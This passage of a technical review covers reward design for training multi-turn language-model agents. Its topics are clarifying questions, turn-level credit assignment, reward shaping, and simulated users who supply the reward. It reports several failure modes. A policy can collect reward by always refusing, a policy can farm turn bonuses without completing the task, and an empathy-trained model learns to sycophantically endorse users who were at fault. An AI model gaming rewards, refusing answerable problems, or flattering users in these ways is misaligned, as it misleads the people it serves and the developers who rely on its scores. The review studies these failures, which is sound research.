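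One of these results is hard to explain. When the policy had to reach only 60% of the baseline, it moved through the lengths quickly and retained 40.9%. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that it advanced too fast to learn, but using no schedule worked much better. The benefit of the schedule may be less certain than it looks from the best setting.

The policy in RLAAR also never has to ask for anything. The simulated user supplies the next fact whether the policy asks a precise question or just writes "Abstain," whereas a real customer might leave if the policy only abstained.

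### Rewarding the choice to ask

Wang and colleagues' method, ICPO, rewards a wider range of replies. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 remove one or two conditions from mathematics problems, so the label again comes from how they built the data. DeepSeek-V3 also sorts the policy's replies into seven types. On an incomplete problem, five types earn a reward of 1: asking one question, asking several, discussing the problem, giving answers for different assumptions, and refusing. A full answer or an empty reply earns 0. On a complete problem, only a correct answer earns 1.

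This discourages guessing, but "I can't answer that" gets the same reward as a precise request for the missing number. A policy that always refuses gets full reward on every incomplete problem and none on the complete ones. Wang and colleagues do not report how often their models ask needless questions when a problem is complete. Their results on ordinary mathematics benchmarks put some limit on how often this happens, because a question there counts as a wrong answer. The larger model averaged 38.2% on six such benchmarks, compared with 37.8% under standard RLVR.

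The reported 75% improvement in multi-turn conversation needs care. The paper describes it as an improvement over standard RLVR, but the accuracy figures show that it is the average gain over the models before any reinforcement learning:

| Model size | Before training | Standard RLVR | ICPO | Gain over untrained | Gain over RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 17.0% | 26.1% | 32.8% | 93% | 26% |
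| 7 billion | 35.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% | 56% | 17% |

The reward for holding back therefore improves on standard RLVR by about 21% on average, or 7 to 8 percentage points. That is still a useful gain, but all of it comes from mathematics problems.

In a search conversation, the agent may need to distinguish an ambiguous question from one that the available documents cannot answer. Mo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, trained ConvAgent to choose between answering, asking for clarification and saying that it found no answer. Annotations in INSCIT, a dataset of information-seeking conversations, show which type of reply is correct. Choosing the correct type earns 1 and choosing a wrong one loses 0.5. The total reward is the score for the answer, plus half of this score, plus half of a score for useful search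 results.

| Model | Clarification accuracy | "No answer" accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ConvAgent without the action reward | 3.67% | 1.42% |
| With the action reward, one shared tag | 78.35% | 6.99% |
| With the action reward, separate tags | 83.19% | 11.51% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 80.21% | 24.86% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 81.50% | 2.21% |

A 7-billion-parameter model trained without the action reward scored 3.67%, while one trained with both the reward and a separate output tag for each type of reply scored 83.19%. The version with a shared tag shows that most of this gain does not depend on the separate tags. But newer Qwen3 models scored between 80% and 84% without this training, about as well as the older model did with it.

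The accuracy figures appear to cover only the turns that call for a given action, so an agent that asked for clarification every time would score 100% for clarification. The deduction of 0.5 is meant to discourage this, and an unnecessary question also forfeits the reward for a good answer. Mo and colleagues do not report how often ConvAgent asks when it should answer, so readers cannot tell how well the deduction works.

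They also do not explain why the agent so rarely recognizes that there is no answer. The prompt they publish may be part of the reason, because it tells the agent to put a "found nothing" message inside the tags for ordinary answers, whereas the reward requires a separate no-answer tag. However, this prompt may be for a different version of the agent. The results also don't show whether the agent answered or asked for clarification on the turns where it failed to recognize that there was no answer.

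### Counting needless questions

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measured two errors: failing to ask about an ambiguous query and asking about a clear one. Their method adds 0.3 if the policy asks about an ambiguous query, subtracts 0.3 for either error, and changes nothing if the policy answers a clear query directly. A second reward scores how much the user's reply helps a frozen model predict the right answer. The labels for ambiguous and clear queries come from the datasets, so they depend on what the annotators considered ambiguous.

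On queries about financial tables, adding the bonus for asking raised the share of ambiguous queries that prompted a clarifying question from 17.1% to 87.3%, and the share of clear queries that did so from 3.6% to 26.0%. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous, so in 1,000 queries the trained model would ask about roughly 140 ambiguous ones and 218 clear ones. About three in five of its questions would be unnecessary. Its answers still improved, from 0.736 to 0.795 on a measure of word overlap with the reference, but that measure does not include the user's time, and each figure comes from a single training run.

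Whether always asking earns more than never asking also depends on the mix of training data. If a fraction $q$ of queries is ambiguous, always asking earns an average bonus of $0.3(2q - 1)$, and never asking earns $-0.3q$, so always asking earns more once $q$ exceeds one third. The financial data are well below that, but one of the other training datasets is 79% ambiguous. A policy could earn a good average bonus on that dataset by asking every time, and the main results include the rate of needless questions only for the financial data.

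*When and What to Ask* (2026) deducts 2 points if the policy is still asking questions on the final turn and 1 point if it gives a wrong answer. On earlier turns, it deducts 2 points for answering too soon and 0.8 for a question that addresses none of the missing information. *Clarify or Answer* (2026) trains the decision to ask as classification on labeled examples and uses reinforcement learning only to improve the question. For software tasks, *Asking What Matters* (2026) gives equal weight to whether questions are non-redundant, varied, answerable and relevant.

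Training can also make a policy ask too little. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), an agent has to work out which object a user means, sometimes by asking two or three questions. In one GRPO run, the policy stopped asking a second question after about 8,000 training episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the cases that called for more. (The value of a question often appears only several turns later, which makes it hard to reward.)

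### Rewarding the use of earlier messages

Sometimes the customer has already supplied the fact the model needs. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking*, Pang, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to quote the relevant earlier messages in its reasoning before it answers. In their example, a spa customer asks whether a membership discount applies to a booking. The model recalls that the discount starts at $150 and that the service costs $180, then concludes that the discount applies.

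The reward has three parts. The first is 1 if the quotations have the right format and 0 otherwise. The second compares the set of messages the model recalled, $\hat{H}$, with a reference set, $H^*$. The third, between −1 and 1, measures how close the answer is to a reference answer by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. The recall part is

$$R_{\text{recall}} = 2.5 \cdot \frac{|\hat{H} \cap H^*|}{|\hat{H} \cup H^*|} - 1.25$$

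The fraction is the intersection over union, which is the number of messages in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose three of twenty earlier messages matter. Recalling exactly those three earns 1.25, leaving one out earns 0.42, and adding one irrelevant message earns 0.63. When relevance is uncertain, recalling too much therefore scores better than recalling too little. Recalling all twenty earns −0.88, which is still better than the −1.25 for recalling nothing. If no earlier message matters, the formula is undefined for a policy that correctly recalls nothing, because it divides zero by zero.

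Another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the reference sets by choosing the smallest group of earlier messages needed for each answer. A program then checked that the answer matched text in those messages. This catches unsupported answers, but if the customer gave the same order number twice, a policy can lose points for quoting the message that isn't in the reference set. The third part also has a weakness, since "We close at five" and "We close at six" are similar in meaning for most purposes, but the difference matters to a customer who plans to arrive at half past five.

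The reinforcement learning stage raised the share of relevant history the model recalled from 85.3% to 92.5%, and the share of questions it answered correctly from 74.1% to 78.9%. Pang and colleagues did not test the three parts of the reward separately, so the recall score's contribution is unknown. Among the failures, excessive recall accounted for 5.3% of cases in eight-turn conversations and 6.1% in 32-turn ones, while missing recall accounted for 23.5% and 35.9%. These figures exclude conversations in which the model quoted too much but still answered correctly.

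## Rewards at each turn and rewards at the end

Credit assignment is the problem of dividing the credit for a result among the turns that led to it. With a single outcome reward, GRPO gives every turn of a conversation the same credit, including turns that contain mistakes. Turn-level rewards are more specific, but the policy can collect them without finishing the task.

In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models with one reward per rollout on two grid puzzles, a slot-machine choice and an online shop. On some of these tasks, performance rose at first and then collapsed as the policy's reasoning shrank to a few repeated phrases. When the reward covered only task success, the models also wrote reasoning that did not match the state of the game. Poor credit assignment can't be the whole cause of the collapse, because the collapse also happened in the slot-machine task,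 which has only one turn.

### Advantages for individual turns

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, changed GRPO so that different turns of one rollout can have different advantages. Their method, MT-GRPO (multi-turn GRPO), gives each turn before the last a turn-level reward. It applies GRPO's advantage formula to the group's rewards for that turn, which produces a turn-level advantage $A^{\text{turn}}_{i,l}$ for turn $l$ of rollout $i$. An outcome advantage $A^{\text{out}}_i$ comes from the final rewards in the same way. In a conversation of $K$ turns, the advantage for turn $k$ is

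$$A_{i,k} = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} A^{\text{turn}}_{i,l} + A^{\text{out}}_i$$

A turn therefore gets credit for itself and for everything after it, but not for what came before. The original formula also has a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies each term once for every turn that separates it from turn $k$. The version above sets $\alpha$ to 1. (*MT-GRPO* is not a reliable label, since *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) uses it for a method that copies the reward for the whole conversation to every turn.)

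In an invented example, a customer wants to move a flight to Friday for at most $50. The policy gets a reward of 1 for asking about the budget in the first turn and another 1 for finding a seat within that budget in the second turn. The outcome reward is 1 if the right reservation has changed after the third turn. The last three columns give the advantages for four rollouts.

| Rollout | Turn rewards | Outcome | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
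|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: asks, finds a cheap seat, rebooks correctly | 1, 1 | 1 | +3.73 | +2.73 | +1.73 |
| B: asks, then picks a seat over budget | 1, 0 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.58 | −0.58 |
| C: doesn't ask, finds a cheap seat by luck, changes the wrong reservation | 0, 1 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.42 | −0.58 |
| D: does neither and fails | 0, 0 | 0 | −2.58 | −1.58 | −0.58 |

Half the rollouts earn each turn-level reward, so its advantage is +1 for the rollouts that earn it and −1 for the rest. The outcome advantage is +1.73 for the successful rollout and −0.58 for each failed one. For B's first turn, the advantages sum to 1 − 1 − 0.58 = −0.58.

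Ordinary GRPO would give every turn in B, C and D an advantage of −0.58. MT-GRPO instead reinforces C's cheap seat and discourages D's first two turns more strongly than GRPO does. But B's good question still gets −0.58, the same as C's failure to ask, because B's next turn cancels the credit. With $\alpha = 0.5$, B's question gets +0.36 and C's failure to ask gets −0.64, but the outcome then counts for only a quarter as much in the first turn as in the last.

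The comparison is fair only if the replies start from the same point in the conversation. Wei and colleagues therefore sample several replies at each turn and continue from each of them. With $G$ replies per turn and $K$ turns, this takes $G^{K-1}$ rollouts, so four replies per turn means 16 rollouts for a three-turn conversation and 262,144 for a ten-turn one. The method also requires every rollout in a group to have the same number of turns. Comparing the same turn number across separate rollouts, as in the example above, takes fewer rollouts, but the comparison can be unfair because the fourth turn may be a search in one conversation and an apology in another.

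Because of these drawbacks, Wei and colleagues tested MT-GRPO only on a two-turn task, in which a 7-billion-parameter model searches Wikipedia once and then answers a trivia question. In the first turn, the model earned rewards for a working search and for results that contained the answer. With MT-GRPO, it answered 50.1% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when the same kinds of reward were combined into one total for the whole rollout. With only an outcome reward, it stopped searching and answered no questions correctly. Even the untrained model scored 4.7%, so that run failed and the 33.5% result is the better comparison.

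The benefit was much smaller in their experiments with PPO, which allowed up to four turns. Turn-level rewards from a judge that had the correct answer gave an average accuracy of 44.7% on seven sets of questions, compared with 43.2% for an outcome reward alone. In another variant, they split each rollout into separate one-turn training examples. The policy learned to earn high turn-level rewards but answered only 29.3% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% when the split examples used only the outcome reward.

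Yang and colleagues describe a possible remedy from work on mathematical reasoning, which is to value a step by the lowest reward that follows it instead of the sum of those rewards. A long series of adequate steps then can't make up for one bad step.

*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using turn-level rewards in conversations with simulated users, in tasks such as travel booking, persuasion and guessing games. How the whole conversation was scored mattered more than how finely the rewards distinguished between turns. Training on the raw turn-level rewards often collapsed, which the paper attributes to how rarely a turn earned anything. The advantage formula suggests how this happens, because it subtracts the group's average conversation score from the reward for a single turn. If the average conversation scores 0.5, a turn that earns nothing has a negative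 advantage even in the best conversation of the group. One of the paper's alternatives reduces this problem by mapping turn-level rewards from the range 0 to 1 onto 0.5 to 1.

### Recalibrating turn rewards for airline service

Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, began with turn-level rewards that they had chosen by intuition. They trained two models on τ-bench airline tasks and evaluated them on 50 tasks from τ²-bench, with four attempts at each. The main rewards before and after recalibration were:

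| Type of turn | Hand-set reward | Recalibrated reward |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call that exactly matches a reference action | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool with some arguments right | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.5 or more |
| Lookup that changes nothing | 0.3 | 0 |
| Database change that is not in the reference | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Tool call that produces an error | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Although an agent has to find a reservation before it can change it, rewarding lookups did nothing to favor success, because they were equally common in successful and failed conversations (50.1% and 50.0%). The average turn-level advantage for a lookup was +0.05, but adding the outcome advantage lowered it to −0.65, so training discouraged lookups despite the reward.

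To recalibrate the rewards, Modecrua and colleagues collected 5,952 rollouts, labeled every turn by type, and measured how strongly each type correlated with success. The procedure sets each reward in proportion to that correlation, or to zero if the correlation is weak. It then computes the resulting advantages and checks whether, on average, they encourage or discourage each type of turn as intended. If not, the developer adjusts the rewards and repeats the process, which usually took two or three rounds.

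The final values still involved some judgment. Errors and unlisted database changes both carry a penalty of 0.1, even though the reported gap in frequency between successful and failed conversations was 76 percentage points for errors and only 1.6 for unlisted database changes.

They also changed the advantage formula. With $r_{i,l}$ as the reward for turn $l$ and $o_i$ as the outcome reward, the new version is

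$$A_{i,k} = \text{norm}\left(\sum_{l=k}^{K-1} 0.9^{\,l-k}\, r_{i,l} + 0.9^{\,K-k}\, o_i\right) + 0.3\,A^{\text{out}}_i$$

Here "norm" stands for GRPO's advantage formula. MT-GRPO applies it to each turn separately and then adds the results, whereas this formula adds the rewards first. A small turn-level reward therefore stays small. The success rates on τ²-bench were:

| Training | 4 billion parameters | 30 billion parameters |
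|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 58.0% |
| MT-GRPO with an outcome reward only | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| MT-GRPO with hand-set turn rewards | 57.3% | 54.0% |
| New formula before recalibration | – | 56.5% |
| Recalibrated rewards | 66.7% | 69.5% |

Training with the hand-set rewards made both models worse. The larger model's success rate was 14 points lower than with an outcome reward alone. Success during training was about 56% in both cases, so a developer watching the training curve would not have seen the problem.

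However, the two runs also used different learning rates, which determine how far each update moves the parameters. Modecrua and colleagues attribute 70% of the 14-point gap to the learning rates, 25% to training signal spent on uninformative turns and 5% to advantages that pointed the wrong way. By their estimate, the rewards therefore account for about four points of the gap.

The evidence that recalibrated turn rewards are better than none is weak. For the larger model, the improvement over the outcome reward was 1.5 points, or three conversations out of 200. The share of tasks it solved in all four attempts rose more, from 44% to 53%. The smaller model's 66.7% was its highest result with this reward design, and its lowest was 59.1%. A later run reached 68.0%, but it also used a new prompt and a better method for comparing tool arguments.

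### When a question pays off later

A turn-level reward can also fail because it arrives too soon. In *Ask or Answer*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2026) trained a model to respond to people who believe false health claims. At each turn, the policy either asks a question or gives its final correction. Simulated users differ in how well they understand health information and how firmly they hold the belief, and the policy has to infer both from what they write.

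Their method, RO-PnR (Reward-Optimized Probe-and-Respond), compares the quality of an answer now with the quality the policy could reach by asking first:

$$r_t(\text{answer}) = R(h_t), \qquad r_t(\text{ask}) = \mathbb{E}[R(h_{\text{end}})] - c\,n_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $h_{\text{end}}$ is the conversation when the policy answers, and $R$ is a quality score between 0 and 1. A judge bases the score on how well the correction suits the user, how clear its evidence is, and how useful its advice is. The constant $c$ is the penalty per question, and $n_t$ is the number of questions so far. With $c = 0.01$, three questions are worth asking only if they are expected to raise the final quality score by more than 0.03.

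To test whether looking ahead matters, Song and colleagues replaced the expected final quality with the gain visible in the user's next response. They also varied the penalty for asking questions. "Utility" in the table is quality minus this penalty.

| Reward | Quality | Turns | Factual errors | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final quality, $c = 0.01$ | 0.72 | 3.56 | 6% | 0.71 |
| Next response only | 0.60 | 2.00 | 12% | 0.60 |
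| Final quality, $c = 0$ | 0.51 | 5.83 | 11% | 0.51 |
| Final quality, $c = 0.03$ | 0.71 | 3.00 | 8% | 0.70 |
| Final quality, $c = 0.05$ | 0.71 | 3.00 | 9% | 0.69 |

When the reward covered only the next response, the policy stopped asking questions too early, and utility was 0.60, compared with 0.71 under the full reward. One answer from the user may improve the conversation very little until the policy can combine it with another. Before any reinforcement learning, the model had reached 0.69 by imitating good conversations. The next-response reward therefore appears to have undone some of what the model had learned, while the full reward added only 0.02.

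The exact penalty for asking a question hardly mattered between 0.01 and 0.05, but removing it was worse than any other change. Surprisingly, this lowered the quality of the final answer as well as lengthening the conversation. One likely reason is that the researchers scored each question in the training data by the best continuation they found after it, although the formula calls for the average. This makes asking look better than it is, and a penalty of zero does nothing to correct the error.

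In a small study, six people preferred RO-PnR's conversations about 80% of the time over those of a system that always asked a fixed number of questions. But the utility figures come from simulated users and a judge, and the quality score doesn't measure whether anyone gave up a false belief.

### Bonuses that preserve the best policy

Reinforcement learning researchers studied turn-by-turn bonuses long before language models. Klassen's (2016) slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent on a simulated bicycle received a reward for riding toward a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

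The slides present a paper of the same name, which gives a general solution. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a certain kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The developer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can represent progress toward the goal. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

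$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, usually 1 for language models. In a conversation, the state is everything said and done so far. Progress earns a bonus, and losing the same progress costs an equal amount, so going in circles earns nothing. They also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Another bonus may still work in a particular task, but only because of something specific to that task.

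Conversations end, and this creates an additional requirement. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the bonuses over $N$ steps. Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\text{total bonus} = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the policy does, but the final potential $\Phi(s_N)$ depends on where the conversation ends, so $\Phi(s_N)$ has to be set to zero. Suppose an agent earns 0.3 for identifying the customer and another 0.3 for finding a suitable flight. When the conversation ends, the agent has to lose 0.6, whether or not it made the booking.

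Typical turn-level bonuses fail this test:

| Bonus | Meets the condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 for every lookup | No | Ten lookups earn 3, however the conversation ends |
| −0.05 for every turn | No | The total depends on the length |
| 1 for the first identity check | No | A failed conversation keeps the 1 |
| Increase in $\Phi$, with decreases ignored | No | The policy can lose progress and earn it again |
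| Every change in $\Phi$, with $\Phi = 0$ at the end | Yes | The total is the same for every conversation |

The fixed bonuses and deductions for the banking agent in *RL-ADA* fail for the same reasons. Sometimes a developer wants to change the best policy, for example by adding a penalty for each turn to make conversations shorter. The theorem does not help determine how large that penalty should be.

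Some newer methods come closer to meeting the condition. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a teaching assistant that earns a bonus when a turn improves its estimate of what kind of learner the user is. They use the potential formula and cite the theorem to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. For a conversation that ends, the guarantee also requires taking back the accumulated bonus. Otherwise the assistant earns more for finishing with a confident estimate of the user, even if it taught nothing.

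*Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) describes a similar bonus for an agent that asks questions to identify a hidden concept. The bonus is the increase in the probability that the agent assigns to the right answer, with no penalty for decreases. If this probability goes from 0.3 to 0.6, drops to 0.3 and returns to 0.6, the agent earns credit for a gain of 0.6, although its real gain is 0.3. The paper leaves decreases unpenalized because a good question can temporarily lower the agent's confidence, but this means the agent can earn extra reward by lowering its confidence and raising it again, as in the bicycle example. The signal does seem useful, since choosing whichever of eight candidate questions produced the largest increase improved task success for models of every size tested.

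The theorem's consequences also depend on the training algorithm. With $\gamma = 1$ and a final potential of zero, the bonuses add up to the same constant for every rollout from the same prompt. Ordinary GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the constant, so the bonuses have no effect. MT-GRPO uses the bonuses, but it divides each turn's rewards by a different standard deviation, so a bonus and its later deduction generally no longer cancel and the theorem's guarantee no longer holds.

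The later potentials still cancel if the rewards from turn $k$ onward are added without a discount before normalizing. The sum is then the outcome reward minus $\Phi(s_k)$, the potential just before that turn. If the potential estimates the chance of success well, an agent that succeeds from a position with an 80% chance gets 0.2 credit for its next turn, and one that succeeds from a position with a 10% chance gets 0.9.

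## Simulated users as the source of the reward

In the training described so far, a simulated user usually plays the customer, and a program or a separate judge gives the score. Emotional support leaves no booking to check and has no reference answer. Some developers therefore give both jobs to one language model, which writes the user's messages and also rates how that user would feel about each reply. (Developers of tutoring models use simulated students in a similar way, while some counseling models learn from a preference reward model instead.)

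### How RLVER works

In *RLVER* (reinforcement learning with verifiable emotion rewards), Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used this kind of reward at Tencent to train a model to comfort people. Each simulated user has a persona, a background story, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention that the policy has to infer from the user's messages.

After every reply, the simulator reasons about how the reply would make this person feel. It writes down the person's inner thoughts, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and then writes the next message to fit the new mood. The conversation ends when the user's emotional goal is met, when the score falls to 0, or after ten turns. If $e_T$ is the final emotion score, the reward for the whole rollout is

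$$r = \begin{cases} e_T / 100 & \text{if the format is valid} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The format condition is a form of gating that applies to a "thinking" version of the policy, which must write its reasoning between two tags before each reply.

In an invented example, a woman describes a quarrel with her sister and secretly wants sincere praise for keeping her temper. The policy first suggests ways to apologize, and her score drops from 50 to 35. It then remarks on her patience, and the score rises to 80 by the end, which gives a reward of 0.8. A policy that praised her from the start and also finished at 80 would get the same reward.

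### What the training achieved

Wang, Ma and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 scenarios and set aside another 100 on the same eight topics for testing. They also tested it on everyday chat, which was not part of the training. In the table, a failure is a conversation on the Sentient Benchmark, an emotional-support test, that ends with an emotion score below 10.

| Training | Thinking | Sentient Benchmark | Failures | General chat |
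|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
| PPO | No | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| PPO | Yes | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GRPO | No | 68.3 | 10% | 49.2 |
| GRPO | Yes | 72.0 | 10% | 53.0 |

The best version scored close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the top model on the benchmark at the time. Its accuracy on a mathematics benchmark fell only slightly, from 77.8% to 76.6%, and its score on a coding benchmark rose from 26.7 to 28.0. The gain in general chat was smaller, and 30% of those conversations still failed.

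Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that GRPO is more stable and that PPO can reach higher scores. The evidence for PPO's advantage is weak. The paper reports the GRPO thinking model's score as 72.0 in one place and 77.7 in another, and on a sample of 30 test conversations tracked during training, GRPO peaked at 83.8 and PPO at 79.7. The benefit of thinking is clearer because it appears with both algorithms and on both tests.

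They also trained the policy with more demanding simulated users, who accepted 33.1% of its support strategies instead of 52.4% and revealed less about their feelings and needs. One might expect harder practice to produce a better model, at least for difficult users. With PPO, it did the opposite:

| Simulated users in training | Thinking | Score with standard users | Score with demanding users |
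|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 79.2 | 59.6 |
| Demanding | Yes | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Standard | No | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Demanding | No | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The likely reason is that a weak model rarely pleases a strict and reserved user, so it gets little feedback about which replies work. Conversations with the demanding users also seldom reached the point where advice was welcome, and the policy's ability to give advice declined. The experiment can't separate the effect of strictness from that of reserve because these users differed in both.

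### Whether the reward is verifiable

Wang, Ma and colleagues call the score verifiable because it is deterministic and follows from explicit reasoning about the persona, the goal and the conversation. They expect it to resist reward hacking better than a preference reward model, which outputs a number with no explanation. When the score drops, a developer can read the simulator's inner thoughts to find out why. They add that the score correlates strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships.

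The inner thoughts are a practical advantage, and the hidden intention gives the simulator something definite to judge against. But in RLVR, as *Tulu 3* introduced it, a program checks the output against a fact, and no fact determines whether a reply should have raised the woman's score by 10 points or by 2. Determinism only means that the same conversation always gets the same score, which is also true of a preference reward model with frozen parameters. By the usual definition, only the check for thinking tags is verifiable, and the rest of the reward is a judge's score.

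The correlation with the questionnaire supports the score as a way to evaluate models, but training can still reinforce replies that the simulator overrates.

The test results can't rule this out, because by default DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and evaluation. The test scenarios were new, but any quirk in how DeepSeek-V3 rates feelings would raise both the training reward and the test score. Wang, Ma and colleagues checked whether the policy was simply writing longer replies and found that it mostly was not. Using DeepSeek-V3 to label the policy's strategies, they also found more praise and deeper empathy during training, while advice remained rare. These findings fit their view that the policy learned real empathy, but they would also fit a policy that learned what DeepSeek-V3 rewards.

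Later work shows that an empathy score can depend heavily on the judge. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same trained model scored 95.77 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, 83.54 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 38.44 with GPT-5.5. It beat an earlier method under all three judges, but the margin ranged from 13 to 55 points, so rankings may be more trustworthy than scores. To make scores more consistent, *EIBench* (2026) uses a rubric that ties score ranges to behavior. People check each of its 2,222 scenarios by hand, but a language model still plays the user.

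### Adversarial users

RLVER's simulated users are honest about their feelings, even when reserved. *Can You Break RLVER?* (S K, Devarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained with RLVER on users who manipulate the conversation. Its Adversarial Empathy Benchmark has six types of user behavior, including gaslighting, escalation and pressure for unconditional validation, and its scoring penalizes formulaic replies. The 480 test conversations covered two RLVER models and two untuned Qwen models, each with and without thinking.

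The RLVER model trained with PPO and thinking had a final score of 0.963, compared with 0.761 for an untuned model of the same size. The difference was statistically significant. None of the RLVER model's conversations collapsed, and it detected the user's hidden intention 47% more often.

A second measure, the Emotional Consistency Score, is meant to assess how well a model tracks a user's emotional state, separately from how well it improves that state. The trained model's score did not differ significantly from that of the untuned 7-billion-parameter model with thinking ($p = 0.650$). Training had made the policy better at improving the user's mood but not measurably better at tracking it. This doesn't prove that the two models track emotions equally well, and S K and colleagues caution against treating the result as evidence about the model's internal understanding.

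The final scores still come from simulated users, and their scale is hard to interpret. The untuned model scored 0.761 with manipulative users here, while RLVER's untuned model scored only 13.3 out of 100 with more cooperative users.

### Users who want to hear that they are right

Even an accurate score from a simulated user can teach the policy something harmful. In one of RLVER's eight topics, the users believe they did nothing wrong and want their conversation partner to agree. Such a user really would feel better if the policy agreed.

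Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, count 24.6% of RLVER's training users as privately seeking this kind of validation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in RLVER's environment with GRPO and varied only that share, from 0% to 50%. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs.

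Without validation-seekers in training, the model endorsed 34% to 36% of the at-fault posters, about the same as the 34% before training. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seekers raised the endorsement rate by 3 to 4 points.

A simple calculation shows why a minority can have this effect. Suppose that agreeing with a user raises the final reward by 0.4 if the user wants validation and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise. If the policy can't tell which users are which, and a share $s$ of them want validation, agreeing with everyone pays whenever

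$$0.4s > 0.1(1-s)$$

or $s > 20\%$. These values are invented, but the policy in the experiment did have little to go on. A user's opening message identified their goal with a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5.

The model had not lost its ability to tell who was at fault. Zhang and colleagues separated that ability from the general readiness to endorse with two standard quantities from signal-detection theory:

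$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here $H$ is the share of not-at-fault posters the model endorses, $F$ is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A larger $d'$ means the model distinguishes the two groups better, and a lower $c$ means it endorses everyone more readily. Before training, $H$ was 0.61 and $F$ was 0.34, so $d'$ was about 0.69 and $c$ about 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered $c$ by 0.46 and raised $d'$ by only 0.12. With these changes from the starting values, the model would endorse about 79% of the posters who were not at fault and 49% of those who were.

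Asking for honesty barely helped. When at-fault posters asked to be told if they were wrong, training with validation-seekers still raised endorsement by 11 points, compared with 13 points when they didn't ask.

A separate judge did not solve the problem either. Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation by a model that saw neither that score nor the user's profile. For posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% validation-seekers and training with none fell only from 17 points to 13. The judge could still read the users' pleased or disappointed messages, so their preference probably still affected the reward. When the policy could see each user's goal during training, it agreed with validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less than before.

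Standard tests of empathy and sycophancy did not detect the change. Some released models show a similar pattern, including RLVER's GRPO model, which endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty 3 to 6 points more often than its base model did. Zhang and colleagues had predicted this pattern for two released models before testing them, and it clearly held for only one. Overall, five of the six usable models showed it. Those models also differ from their base models in more than the mix of users. The controlled experiments are stronger evidence, but they mostly cover one policy, one simulator and single replies to posts. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward disagreement, but they have not shown that this works. They did try penalizing endorsement, but the results varied from run to run.

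### How simulated users differ from real ones

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated and human users in conversations with agents. The conversations had similar lengths, but simulated users included polite expressions in 39.2% of their turns, against 19.9% for people, and asked questions about twice as often. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) points out that a simulator can also judge the quality of a conversation differently from people. In RLVER, both kinds of error affect the policy, because the same model writes the user's messages and gives the score.

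Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, derived a limit on how much the first kind can matter. Let $\delta_i$ measure how far the simulator's distribution of next messages differs from a real user's at turn $i$, on a scale from 0 to 2. For a conversation of $H$ turns with a reward of at most $R_{\max}$ in size at each turn, the difference between what a policy earns with real users and with simulated ones satisfies

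$$|J_{\text{real}} - J_{\text{sim}}| \le R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

An error in the first turn has the largest multiplier because it can change every turn after it. If $\delta$ is the same in every turn, the sum over $H$ turns is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is $15\delta$ for five turns and $55\delta$ for ten.

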